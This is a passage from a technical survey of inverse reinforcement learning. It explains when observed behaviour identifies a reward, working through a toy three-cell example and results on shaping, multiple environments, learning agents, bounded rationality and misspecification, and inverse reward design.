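A perfect optimiser moves right from s0 for any x below 0.81, so an observer can train one in the same row without knowing x. More generally, Skalse and colleagues showed that optimal policies, Boltzmann-rational policies, noisy comparisons and preferences over gambles each provide enough information to find an optimal policy in the environment where the observer collected the data, at least in the states that policy visits.

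The ambiguity matters if a bounded agent will use the reward. Optimal behaviour in the row is compatible with both positive and negative x, but the one-step planner described earlier takes the left exit if x is positive and avoids it if x is negative. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would reveal more about the reward, but not which potential to use, and the choice of potential can also change the planner's behaviour.

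It also matters if the observer wants to understand the agent. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that preferences inferred in order to imitate someone need not be that person's real ones, as long as they help with the imitation. They do need to be the real ones when the aim is to find out what the person wants.

### Using an inferred reward in a new environment

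One reason to infer a reward instead of copying a policy is to predict behaviour after the environment changes. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial transactions. Investors' current trades do not show how they would trade under the tax, but their preferences might.

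Ambiguity that was harmless in the original environment can lower an agent's performance when the environment changes. Suppose an observer of optimal behaviour in the three-cell row guesses that x is 0.7. If someone adds two cells before the right exit, that exit is worth 0.656 from s0. An agent trained on the guess leaves by the left exit and earns 0.2 instead of 0.656.

This kind of failure can occur even when the observer knows the shortfalls exactly. If the observer sets v to zero in every cell, moving right earns 0 everywhere and moving left earns −0.61, −0.171 and −0.19. This reward fits a Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour perfectly. Now suppose a locked door blocks every attempt to move right from s1 to s2. The agent can no longer reach the right exit, so it should take the left exit for 0.2. With the inferred reward, it keeps trying to move right forever, because each attempt earns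 0 and leaving earns −0.61.

A shaped reward that depends on the next state would have produced the correct behaviour at the door. With Φ = V*, a failed push from s1 to s1 gets a reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09, and the agent then prefers the left exit. But the observer never saw a push fail, so the data give no reason to assign that transition −0.09 rather than 0.

This problem with redistribution is an instance of Skalse and colleagues' theorem, described earlier. Wherever the transition probabilities change, redistribution can give the inferred reward any average under the new probabilities. No amount of data on optimal or Boltzmann-rational policies can rule out redistribution, because it leaves the original Q-values unchanged.

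Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action rules out redistribution, but v remains ambiguous. The reward that kept the agent pushing against the door already met this requirement.

### Observing the agent in several environments

An observer who can change the environment can rule out many of these rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity is about how the reward is expressed, such as its scale (dollars or cents) or an added constant, and in their setting no experiment with an optimal agent can remove it. Experimental ambiguity comes from having observed too few environments, and the right experiments can remove it.

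Amin and Singh consider an agent whose reward depends only on the state, and an observer who can choose any transition probabilities. In the first experiments, the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and similar experiments find the worst one. In each remaining state, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying there forever and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds by binary search shows where the state's reward lies between those of the best and worst states.

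One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and a precision of ε. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough. These experiments determine the reward except for its scale and an additive constant, unless the reward is the same in every state, in which case the agent may behave arbitrarily.

Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. With a single maze, the best combination of maze and selection rule they tried still misestimated the reward of at least one cell by more than 5. They also proved that an observer choosing from a limited set of environments needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy if it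 always picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards.

Entropy-regularised agents reveal more in each environment, and two environments can be enough. Each agent's policy leaves its own value function undetermined, so a change to the reward goes unnoticed only if it counts as shaping for both agents. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

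w₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ T₁(s′|s, a)w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ T₂(s′|s, a)w₂(s′)

holds for all states and actions only when at least one of the functions w₁ and w₂ is constant. They proved that the two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant, provided the agents share the same reward and the observer knows the temperature.

Rolland and colleagues turned this into a condition that a computer can check. It uses a matrix formed by placing I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side for each action a, then stacking the results for all actions. With n states, the policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. The two value functions have 2n unknown values, and the rank is one less because the constant remains undetermined. The condition held in all 100 of their randomly generated examples with 18 states and five actions. It also held in a grid of 100 cells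 when the agent's moves failed more often in one environment than in the other.

### Changing only the discount factor

Two agents in the same environment are sometimes enough to identify a reward if they have different discount factors. When moves never fail, Rolland and colleagues' condition for this case can be checked by drawing a line between two states whenever the agent can choose between them in a single move. The condition holds exactly when these lines connect all the states.

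In the three-cell row, with the exits counted as one state, the agent chooses between the exit and s1 when it is in s0 or s2, and between s0 and s2 when it is in s1. The lines therefore form two separate groups. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 leave one number undetermined, because neither agent would behave differently if the designer made all of these changes together:

| Move | Added reward |
|---|---|
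| From s0 or s2 to an exit | 1 |
| From s0 or s2 to s1 | 1.45 |
| From s1 in either direction | −1.4 |

An agent with a third discount factor would resolve this. So would letting the agents stay in s0, because this connects the two groups. The rewards would then be determined exactly, without even an unknown constant, because the exits are known to have a value of zero.

A deadline can also help, because an agent's choices may change as the deadline approaches even though its reward does not. Cao and colleagues proved that observing one entropy-regularised agent can then determine the reward up to a constant. When moves never fail, this is possible if the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every state within d moves, the deadline is at least d + 1 moves away, and the observer knows the reward at the deadline. If the reward changes over time, the observer needs further assumptions.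 *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward changes rarely or depends on only a few features.

All these results assume that the observer knows the policies and transition probabilities exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that small estimation errors can cause large errors in the inferred reward when the equations are nearly redundant, for example because two environments are almost the same.

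### Rewards that no number of environments can identify

Some parts of a reward never affect behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot earns an extra 5 on sunny days whatever it does. The robot cannot influence the weather, so the bonus doesn't change its choices in any climate. The weather is an exogenous variable, meaning that it changes independently of the robot's actions and of the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues proved that if the state includes such a variable, observing any number of agents cannot determine the reward up to a constant.

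The inferred reward may still transfer to new environments. Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward compatible with the observed agents leads to optimal behaviour in a new environment if and only if observing another agent there would not rule out any of those rewards. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent. After they observed agents under four wind distributions, further agents added no information. The inferred reward was still wrong, but it produced the optimal policy under a new wind distribution.

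Rolland and colleagues also studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Observing the firm's behaviour at two levels of volatility was not enough to identify its reward, but it was enough to predict its behaviour at a third, much higher level. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), they could recover it exactly.

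In games, a player's best choice also depends on what the other player does, so an observer may need to see the player face different opponents. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that observing one fixed pair of policies is not always enough to recover a player's exact reward, or even a reward that leads to nearly the same best responses.

### Choosing demonstrations and using imperfect ones

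Demonstrations are often expensive to collect, so recent work studies how to choose them. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose from a fixed set of environments. Their method first uses each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

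After n rounds, an agent that uses the inferred reward loses at most an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/n, even in the worst of the available environments. The number of environments affects this rate only through the length of the first phase. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to infer an equally transferable reward. For environments outside the set, the guarantee includes an extra error that more data cannot remove.

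Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use several imperfect demonstrators. The observer needs to know only an upper limit on how much return each one loses, and keeps the rewards under which no demonstrator exceeds its limit. Suppose one demonstrator in the three-cell row always takes the left exit and loses at most 0.65. Then x must be at least 0.81 − 0.65 = 0.16, a lower bound that an optimal demonstrator who only moves right could not provide. If another demonstrator always moves right and loses at most 0.1, x can be at most 0.91.

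Kim and colleagues proved that enough imperfect demonstrators can determine which rewards would make the true optimal policy optimal, even if none of the demonstrators is close to optimal. The observer needs a correct limit on how much each demonstrator loses compared with optimal behaviour, and the demonstrations together have to rule out every reward under which the true optimal policy would do badly. In a task that never ends, however, a constant reward satisfies every limit, because every policy is optimal under it. The observer therefore needs another rule for choosing a useful reward from those that remain, as Ng and Russell did.

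## What an imperfect agent's behaviour reveals about a reward

An optimal agent in the three-cell row reveals only that x, the reward at the left exit, is below 0.81. A short-sighted agent can reveal more. If it plans with a discount factor of 0.6, it values the right exit at 0.6² = 0.36 from s0, so it goes right when x is 0.2 and left when x is 0.5.

A limit on planning can also hide information. The one-step planner leaves by the left exit, which shows only that x is above 0. It never enters s2, so its behaviour gives no information about the right exit. An observer who also watched a three-step planner go right would know that x is between 0 and 0.81.

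These inferences require the observer to know the agent's limits. An observer who doesn't know them can infer much less, and one who assumes the wrong limits may confidently infer the wrong reward.

### Watching an agent learn

An agent's early choices can distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behaviour once learning ends. Suppose an ε-greedy Q-learner with ε = 0.1 starts with all its Q-values at zero and first leaves by the left exit. If x is 0.2, its estimate for that exit becomes positive, and it moves left with probability 95% on its next visit to s0. If x is −0.1, that probability is 5%. After enough experience, the learner moves right 95% of the time in both cases.

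Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, worked out what two successive policies reveal. Their learner earns the entropy bonus described earlier. It computes the Q-values of its current policy π₁, bonus included, and then applies the softmax rule to them to get its next policy π₂. So τ ln π₂(a|s) equals the Q-value minus a number that depends only on the state. Shaping changes Q-values in just this way. The observer can therefore treat τ ln π₂ as the Q-values of π₁ under a shaped version of the reward, and solve the Bellman equation for that version:

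R̄(s, a) = τ ln π₂(a|s) + τγ Σₛ′ T(s′|s, a) KL(π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′)).

If the true reward depends only on the state and moves never fail, the observer can then recover it up to an added constant. Otherwise, shaping remains undetermined. In both cases, the observer can infer the same about the reward from one step of learning as from the finished policy.

The observer has to know which stage the learner has reached. Suppose a learner with a temperature of 1 starts by moving at random in the three-cell row, then improves its policy once. From s0, it now moves right 90% of the time. An observer who knows this history and the other rewards can calculate that x is 0.2. With that reward, the finished policy would move right 96.5% of the time. An observer who mistakes the current policy for the finished one would infer that x is about 1.45, which is higher than the reward at the right exit.

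Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula on a small grid with exact policies. The learner's score rose from −19.7 to 0.72 in one improvement, while an observer who optimised the recovered reward scored 5.68, the maximum. They then gave the observer only 1,000 sampled actions per improvement and the wrong temperature, 0.7 instead of 0.3. They also tried learners that do not follow the assumed rule.

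| Learner | Improvements observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the assumed rule | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimum | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

On simulated robots, the observer saw part of a PPO learner's training, then trained on the reward it inferred. On a scale where 0 is the performance of the first observed policy and 1 that of the last, the observer scored between about 1.40 and 1.53 on three robots, but −0.99 on a hopping robot. Jacq and colleagues suggest that this robot fell so often early in training that the method wrongly inferred that lying on the ground was a goal. The scores above 1 are less impressive than they look because the observed learners had stopped well before reaching their best performance.

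Real learners also get worse at times, which conflicts with the assumption of steady improvement. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume only that the learner changes its policy's parameters θ in the direction that increases its expected return fastest. They take the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, with weights ω. Each step is then

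θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = αₜDₜω,

where αₜ is the learning rate and Dₜ is a matrix that describes how each parameter affects the expected total of each feature. If the observer knows everything except ω, ordinary least squares gives the weights. Their algorithm, LOGEL, also estimates the parameters and learning rates from the learner's actions. This leaves the scale of the reward open, since doubling the learning rates and halving the weights predicts the same steps.

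Least squares has a unique solution only if every combination of features affects the steps. A combination that amounts to shaping doesn't affect them, because shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. LOGEL therefore avoids the usual ambiguity only if no combination of its features amounts to shaping.

In a grid with five kinds of region, LOGEL recovered the weights from a single learning step when it had enough data to estimate the gradient well, and from several steps when it had less. It also worked for Q-learning and two other learners that don't follow the gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the learner that does follow it. On the hopping robot, LOGEL found a good reward where the earlier method had failed. Part of that advantage may come from the features, because Ramponi and colleagues gave LOGEL just two, the distance moved and the size of the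 action, while the earlier method had to fit a neural network.

### Inferring rewards from when an agent stops exploring

How much an agent explores limits how precisely an observer can infer its reward. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies this in a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and several actions, called arms, whose rewards are random. The observer sees which arms the agent pulls but not the rewards it receives. An agent that already knows the best arm reveals only that the others are worse.

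An agent that is still learning reveals how much worse the other arms are than the best one. One standard algorithm pulls all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its average reward falls behind the best average by twice a confidence width. After t pulls of each arm in a run of T rounds, this width is √(2 ln T / t). An observer can therefore estimate how far an arm is behind the best from the number of pulls before the agent drops it. In a run of 10,000 rounds, an arm dropped after 295 pulls is worse than the best by about 0.5, and one dropped after 1,842 pulls is worse by about 0.2.

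Guo and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee an error much smaller than 1/√n when estimating the reward of an arm that the agent pulls n times on average. Their estimators come within a logarithmic factor of this limit for two families of algorithms. An observer who saw the rewards themselves could do little better. Observers learn the least from the agents that learn fastest, because those agents stop pulling bad arms soonest.

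The observer has to know the algorithm, but not every detail of it. Without knowing the constants in the confidence width, the observer can still work out that one arm is twice as far behind the best arm as another is. With some algorithms, though, even these relative gaps can't be recovered from the timing of the pulls. For example, if an agent pulls arms at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to the one with the highest average, its choice shows which arm is probably best, but the timing of its pulls carries no information about the gaps.

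Guo and colleagues also simulated a search for the best way to charge a battery, based partly on real measurements. An observer who saw only the order of the experiments could estimate the battery lifetimes under 20 charging methods, and the estimates improved as the search went on. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) extends the problem to an observer that updates the inferred reward after every action, such as a system that recommends films to someone still discovering which ones they like.

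### When irrational behaviour is more informative

Agents that never learn can also reveal more through their mistakes. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality by changing parts of the Bellman equation. For example, an optimistic agent overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a myopic one discounts the future too heavily. The observer knew the type and degree of irrationality and used Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of 64 possible rewards.

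In 20 random environments with ten states each, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had at least one setting at which 30 observed actions revealed more about the reward than a rational agent's actions did. Optimism revealed the most. Chan and colleagues compared the best setting of each kind, so the result doesn't show that irrationality usually helps. Many settings, especially extreme ones, revealed less than rational behaviour.

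A driving simulation shows why a limit on an agent's planning can help identify its reward. The simulated driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead and had one of four possible rewards, which gave different weights to speed.

| Planning depth | Observer's error (log loss) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

Guessing without any observations gives an error of ln 4, or 1.386. With a planning depth of 7, the driver merged into traffic in much the same way under all four rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing. With shorter plans, a driver who cared enough about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road.

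Chan and colleagues also proved that, in some environments, an observer can learn nothing about the reward from a rational agent's policy but can identify it exactly from a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy. The proof assumes that the observer knows the exact action probabilities, which would take unlimited data.

### When the observer does not know the agent's limits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without any knowledge of the agent's limits. Their argument has four premises:

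1. Behaviour comes from a planner applied to a reward. A planner is any function that turns a reward into a policy, so it includes all the agent's biases and limits.
2. The observer knows the agent's whole policy but has no other information about the planner or the reward.
3. Among the pairs of planner and reward that fit the policy, the observer prefers those with the shortest description.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable has a longer description than the simplest pairs.

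The first two premises already imply that any reward fits any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. In the three-cell row, for example, all these pairs explain an agent that moves right in every cell:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises the return | 0.2 at the left exit, 1 at the right exit |
| Minimises the return | −0.2 at the left exit, −1 at the right exit |
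| Maximises the immediate reward | 1 for moving right, 0 for moving left |
| Always moves right | 0 everywhere |

The third premise is a form of Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A short program can compute the policy from any pair that fits it, by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last two pairs in the table each consist of the policy plus a few lines of code. They are therefore almost as simple as the policy, which puts them among the simplest explanations of any behaviour.

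Simplicity also fails to separate a reward from its opposite. A program only has to reverse two signs to turn the first pair in the table into the second. An observer who picked the wrong pair would conclude that the agent wants the opposite of what it actually wants.

The fourth premise is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable account of a person has to specify the strength of hundreds of biases, and that people from different cultures, or even the same person at different times, disagree about what counts as rational. If the conjecture is true, choosing by simplicity favours the wrong pairs. Even if it is false, simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite, because that part of the argument doesn't use the fourth premise.

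These results depend on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has a one-character name, but they would need to know that pair first.

Observing the agent in more environments doesn't reveal whether it maximises a reward or minimises the negated reward, because the two planners behave identically in every environment. Observing it learn doesn't help either. If a Q-learner's rewards and initial values are negated, and it uses the lowest estimates wherever the original uses the highest, it makes the same moves because every entry in its table is always the negative of the original's.

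### Adding assumptions or other evidence

The theorem is an objection to inferring a reward from behaviour and simplicity alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer also needs assumptions about rationality or about which rewards are plausible. People regularly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. The methods in the previous section each assume that the agent is optimal, is nearly optimal, or makes mistakes of a known form.

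An observer who knows what an agent wants in some tasks could learn its biases there and then infer its rewards in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with neural networks that imitate the agent's planner. They assumed that the agent plans the same way in similar tasks. They trained one network on 7,000 small grid worlds with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In another method, which had no known rewards, they first trained the network to plan optimally and then learned the planner and the rewards together.

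The experiment used 12 simulated demonstrators, half of them with random noise in their choices. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner earned with the inferred rewards, averaged over the demonstrators.

| Observer's method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
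| Assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last row fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without the assumption that the demonstrator is nearly optimal, the method learned almost nothing useful.

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning demonstrators' biases was not yet worthwhile, because the networks planned less accurately than an exact algorithm. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards. Their full results are more favourable to learning, because the exact planner did better for all six demonstrators without noise but worse for five of the six with noise. For the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, it reached only 8.7%, compared with 91.4%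 for the network. However, the network was given the rewards for the first 7,000 tasks, and the experiments don't show how an observer could know a real person's rewards in those tasks.

Evidence from inside the agent can also help identify its reward. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his cards are better. She calls in both cases, but the steps of her reasoning differ. To use this evidence, an observer has to know what the parts of the reasoning stand for, which is much harder to establish in a brain than in a labelled program.

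### Assuming the wrong limits

Most methods assume a model of the agent, which is never exactly right for a person. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which errors in the model are harmless. It proves that a model that assumes optimal behaviour is not robust to any errors. A model that assumes Boltzmann rationality is robust to many, at least if the observer only wants a reward with the right optimal policies, and the entropy-regularised model lies in between. None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

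*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* shows which errors are tolerable when the assumed model of the agent is Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised. An error is tolerable exactly when, for every true reward, the agent behaves as the assumed model would with some reward close to the true one in STARC distance.

A wrong temperature meets this condition. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent in the three-cell row has a temperature of 1 and the observer assumes 2. The observer then infers shortfalls for moving left of 1.22, 0.342 and 0.38, twice the correct values, which leaves the order of all policies unchanged. But the error does matter if the observer already knows all the rewards except x, because the observer then infers x = 0.81 − 1.22 = −0.41 instead of 0.2. For the entropy-regularised model, Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong weight on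 the entropy bonus is the only error that preserves the order of all policies.

A slightly wrong discount factor can be far more harmful. Suppose an optimal agent in the row uses 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. The observer may then infer the original reward plus 0.89Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because adding this term doesn't change which behaviour is optimal at a discount factor of 0.89. If the potential Φ is 100 in s2 and 0 elsewhere, entering s2 earns 89 and leaving by the right exit earns −99. At 0.89, the trip from s1 to the right exit is worth 0.89, so moving right is optimal and the inferred reward fits the observed behaviour. At the true factor of 0.9, the same trip is worth 89 − 89.1 = −0.1, so an agent trained on the inferred reward would take the left exit.

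*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that such failures can occur no matter how close the two discount factors are. Even then, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same holds for small differences in transition probabilities, except that the failure comes from redistribution rather than shaping.

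Even with the right model, small errors in the estimated policy can lead an observer to infer the wrong reward. If the only reward in the row is 0.001 at the left exit, a Boltzmann-rational agent at temperature 1 moves left from s0 50.005% of the time. If that reward is at the right exit instead, the agent moves left 49.98% of the time. The two rewards favour opposite exits, but an observer would need millions of visits to s0 to tell them apart.

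These are worst cases, and some depend on extreme rewards. In the discount example, a potential of 10 instead of 100 would not have misled the agent. An observer who can rule out large potentials in advance is better protected, provided the true reward is still among the candidates.

Chan and colleagues' simulations give a better idea of typical errors. When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its inferred probabilities were often worse than its initial ones. In one grid, a myopic agent walked to a small nearby reward because it couldn't see a larger one further away, and the observer concluded that the nearby reward was almost as large as the distant one. When the observer assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength, it often did much better than with the Boltzmann model. Even confusing two kinds of myopia did less harm than assuming Boltzmann rationality.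 These results don't contradict the theorem about discount factors, because the observers chose from a small set of rewards that left little room for large potentials.

### Inferring a designer's aims from the agent reward

An observer who can read the agent reward directly may still not know what the designer wants. In Fish-or-Bait, the best agent reward for some agent lifetimes was negative for eating fish, the outcome the designer valued most. In the three-cell row, a designer who values the left exit at 0.2 may give a one-step planner a reward of −0.1 there to keep it from leaving too early. The observer can use the agent reward as evidence about the designer reward only by also taking the agent and the environment into account.

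*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats this as a problem of inference. The designer has a true reward in mind, writes a proxy for it, and checks the proxy in a training environment. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that the designer is likely to choose a proxy that leads to high true reward there. In other words, the designer approximately solves the optimal reward problem. In the notation of that problem, the probability that a designer with reward R_D chooses agent reward R is

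P(R | R_D) ∝ exp(β E[U_D(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩]),

where β measures how reliably the designer picks good agent rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

P(R_D | R) ∝ P(R | R_D) P(R_D),

where P(R_D) is the observer's initial probability for each designer reward. To make the choice probabilities add up to 1, the observer also has to know which other agent rewards the designer could have chosen and how the agent would have behaved with them.

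Suppose the designer in the three-cell row could choose only between 0.2 and −0.1 as the agent reward for the left exit, and chose −0.1. The right exit gives 1 in every case, β is 5, and the designer adds up reward over one episode without discounting. The table shows how likely this choice was under three possible designer rewards for the left exit.

| Designer reward at the left exit | Chance of choosing −0.1 for a one-step planner | Chance of choosing −0.1 for a perfect optimiser |
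|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 99.6% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 98.2% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 50% |

If the agent is a one-step planner, the choice shows that the designer prefers the right exit, but gives little evidence for distinguishing −0.1 from 0.2. If the agent is a perfect optimiser, the choice shows nothing, because both agent rewards send it to the right exit. Someone who took the agent reward at face value would infer −0.1 in both cases.

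The main experiment in *Inverse Reward Design* concerns features missing from the training environment. A designer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training maps contain no lava, so the designer's choice gives no evidence about the value of lava. On a new map with lava, a robot that follows the written reward literally may drive through it, while one that infers a range of rewards the designer might have intended, and plans cautiously across them, tends to go around it. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the results as a reduction in reward hacking.

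Suppose the right exit in the three-cell row closes, and a cautious agent can't tell whether the left exit is worth −0.1 or 0.2. It will stay in the row to avoid a possible loss of 0.1, and will miss out on 0.2 if that is the true value. Evidence from a second environment could distinguish the two values. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment. The method combines these rewards as independent evidence about the true reward. In a row with only a left exit, the designer would want the agent to leave if the exit were worth 0.2 but not if it were worth −0.1.

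The assumption that designers choose well is questionable, since many participants in Booth and colleagues' study had discarded a reward that, with some algorithm, worked better than the one they submitted. A low β allows for random mistakes, but not for systematic ones, such as always testing with the same learner. The formula also assumes that the designer wants the agent to succeed. A designer with the opposite reward who tried to make the agent fail would choose agent rewards with the same probabilities.
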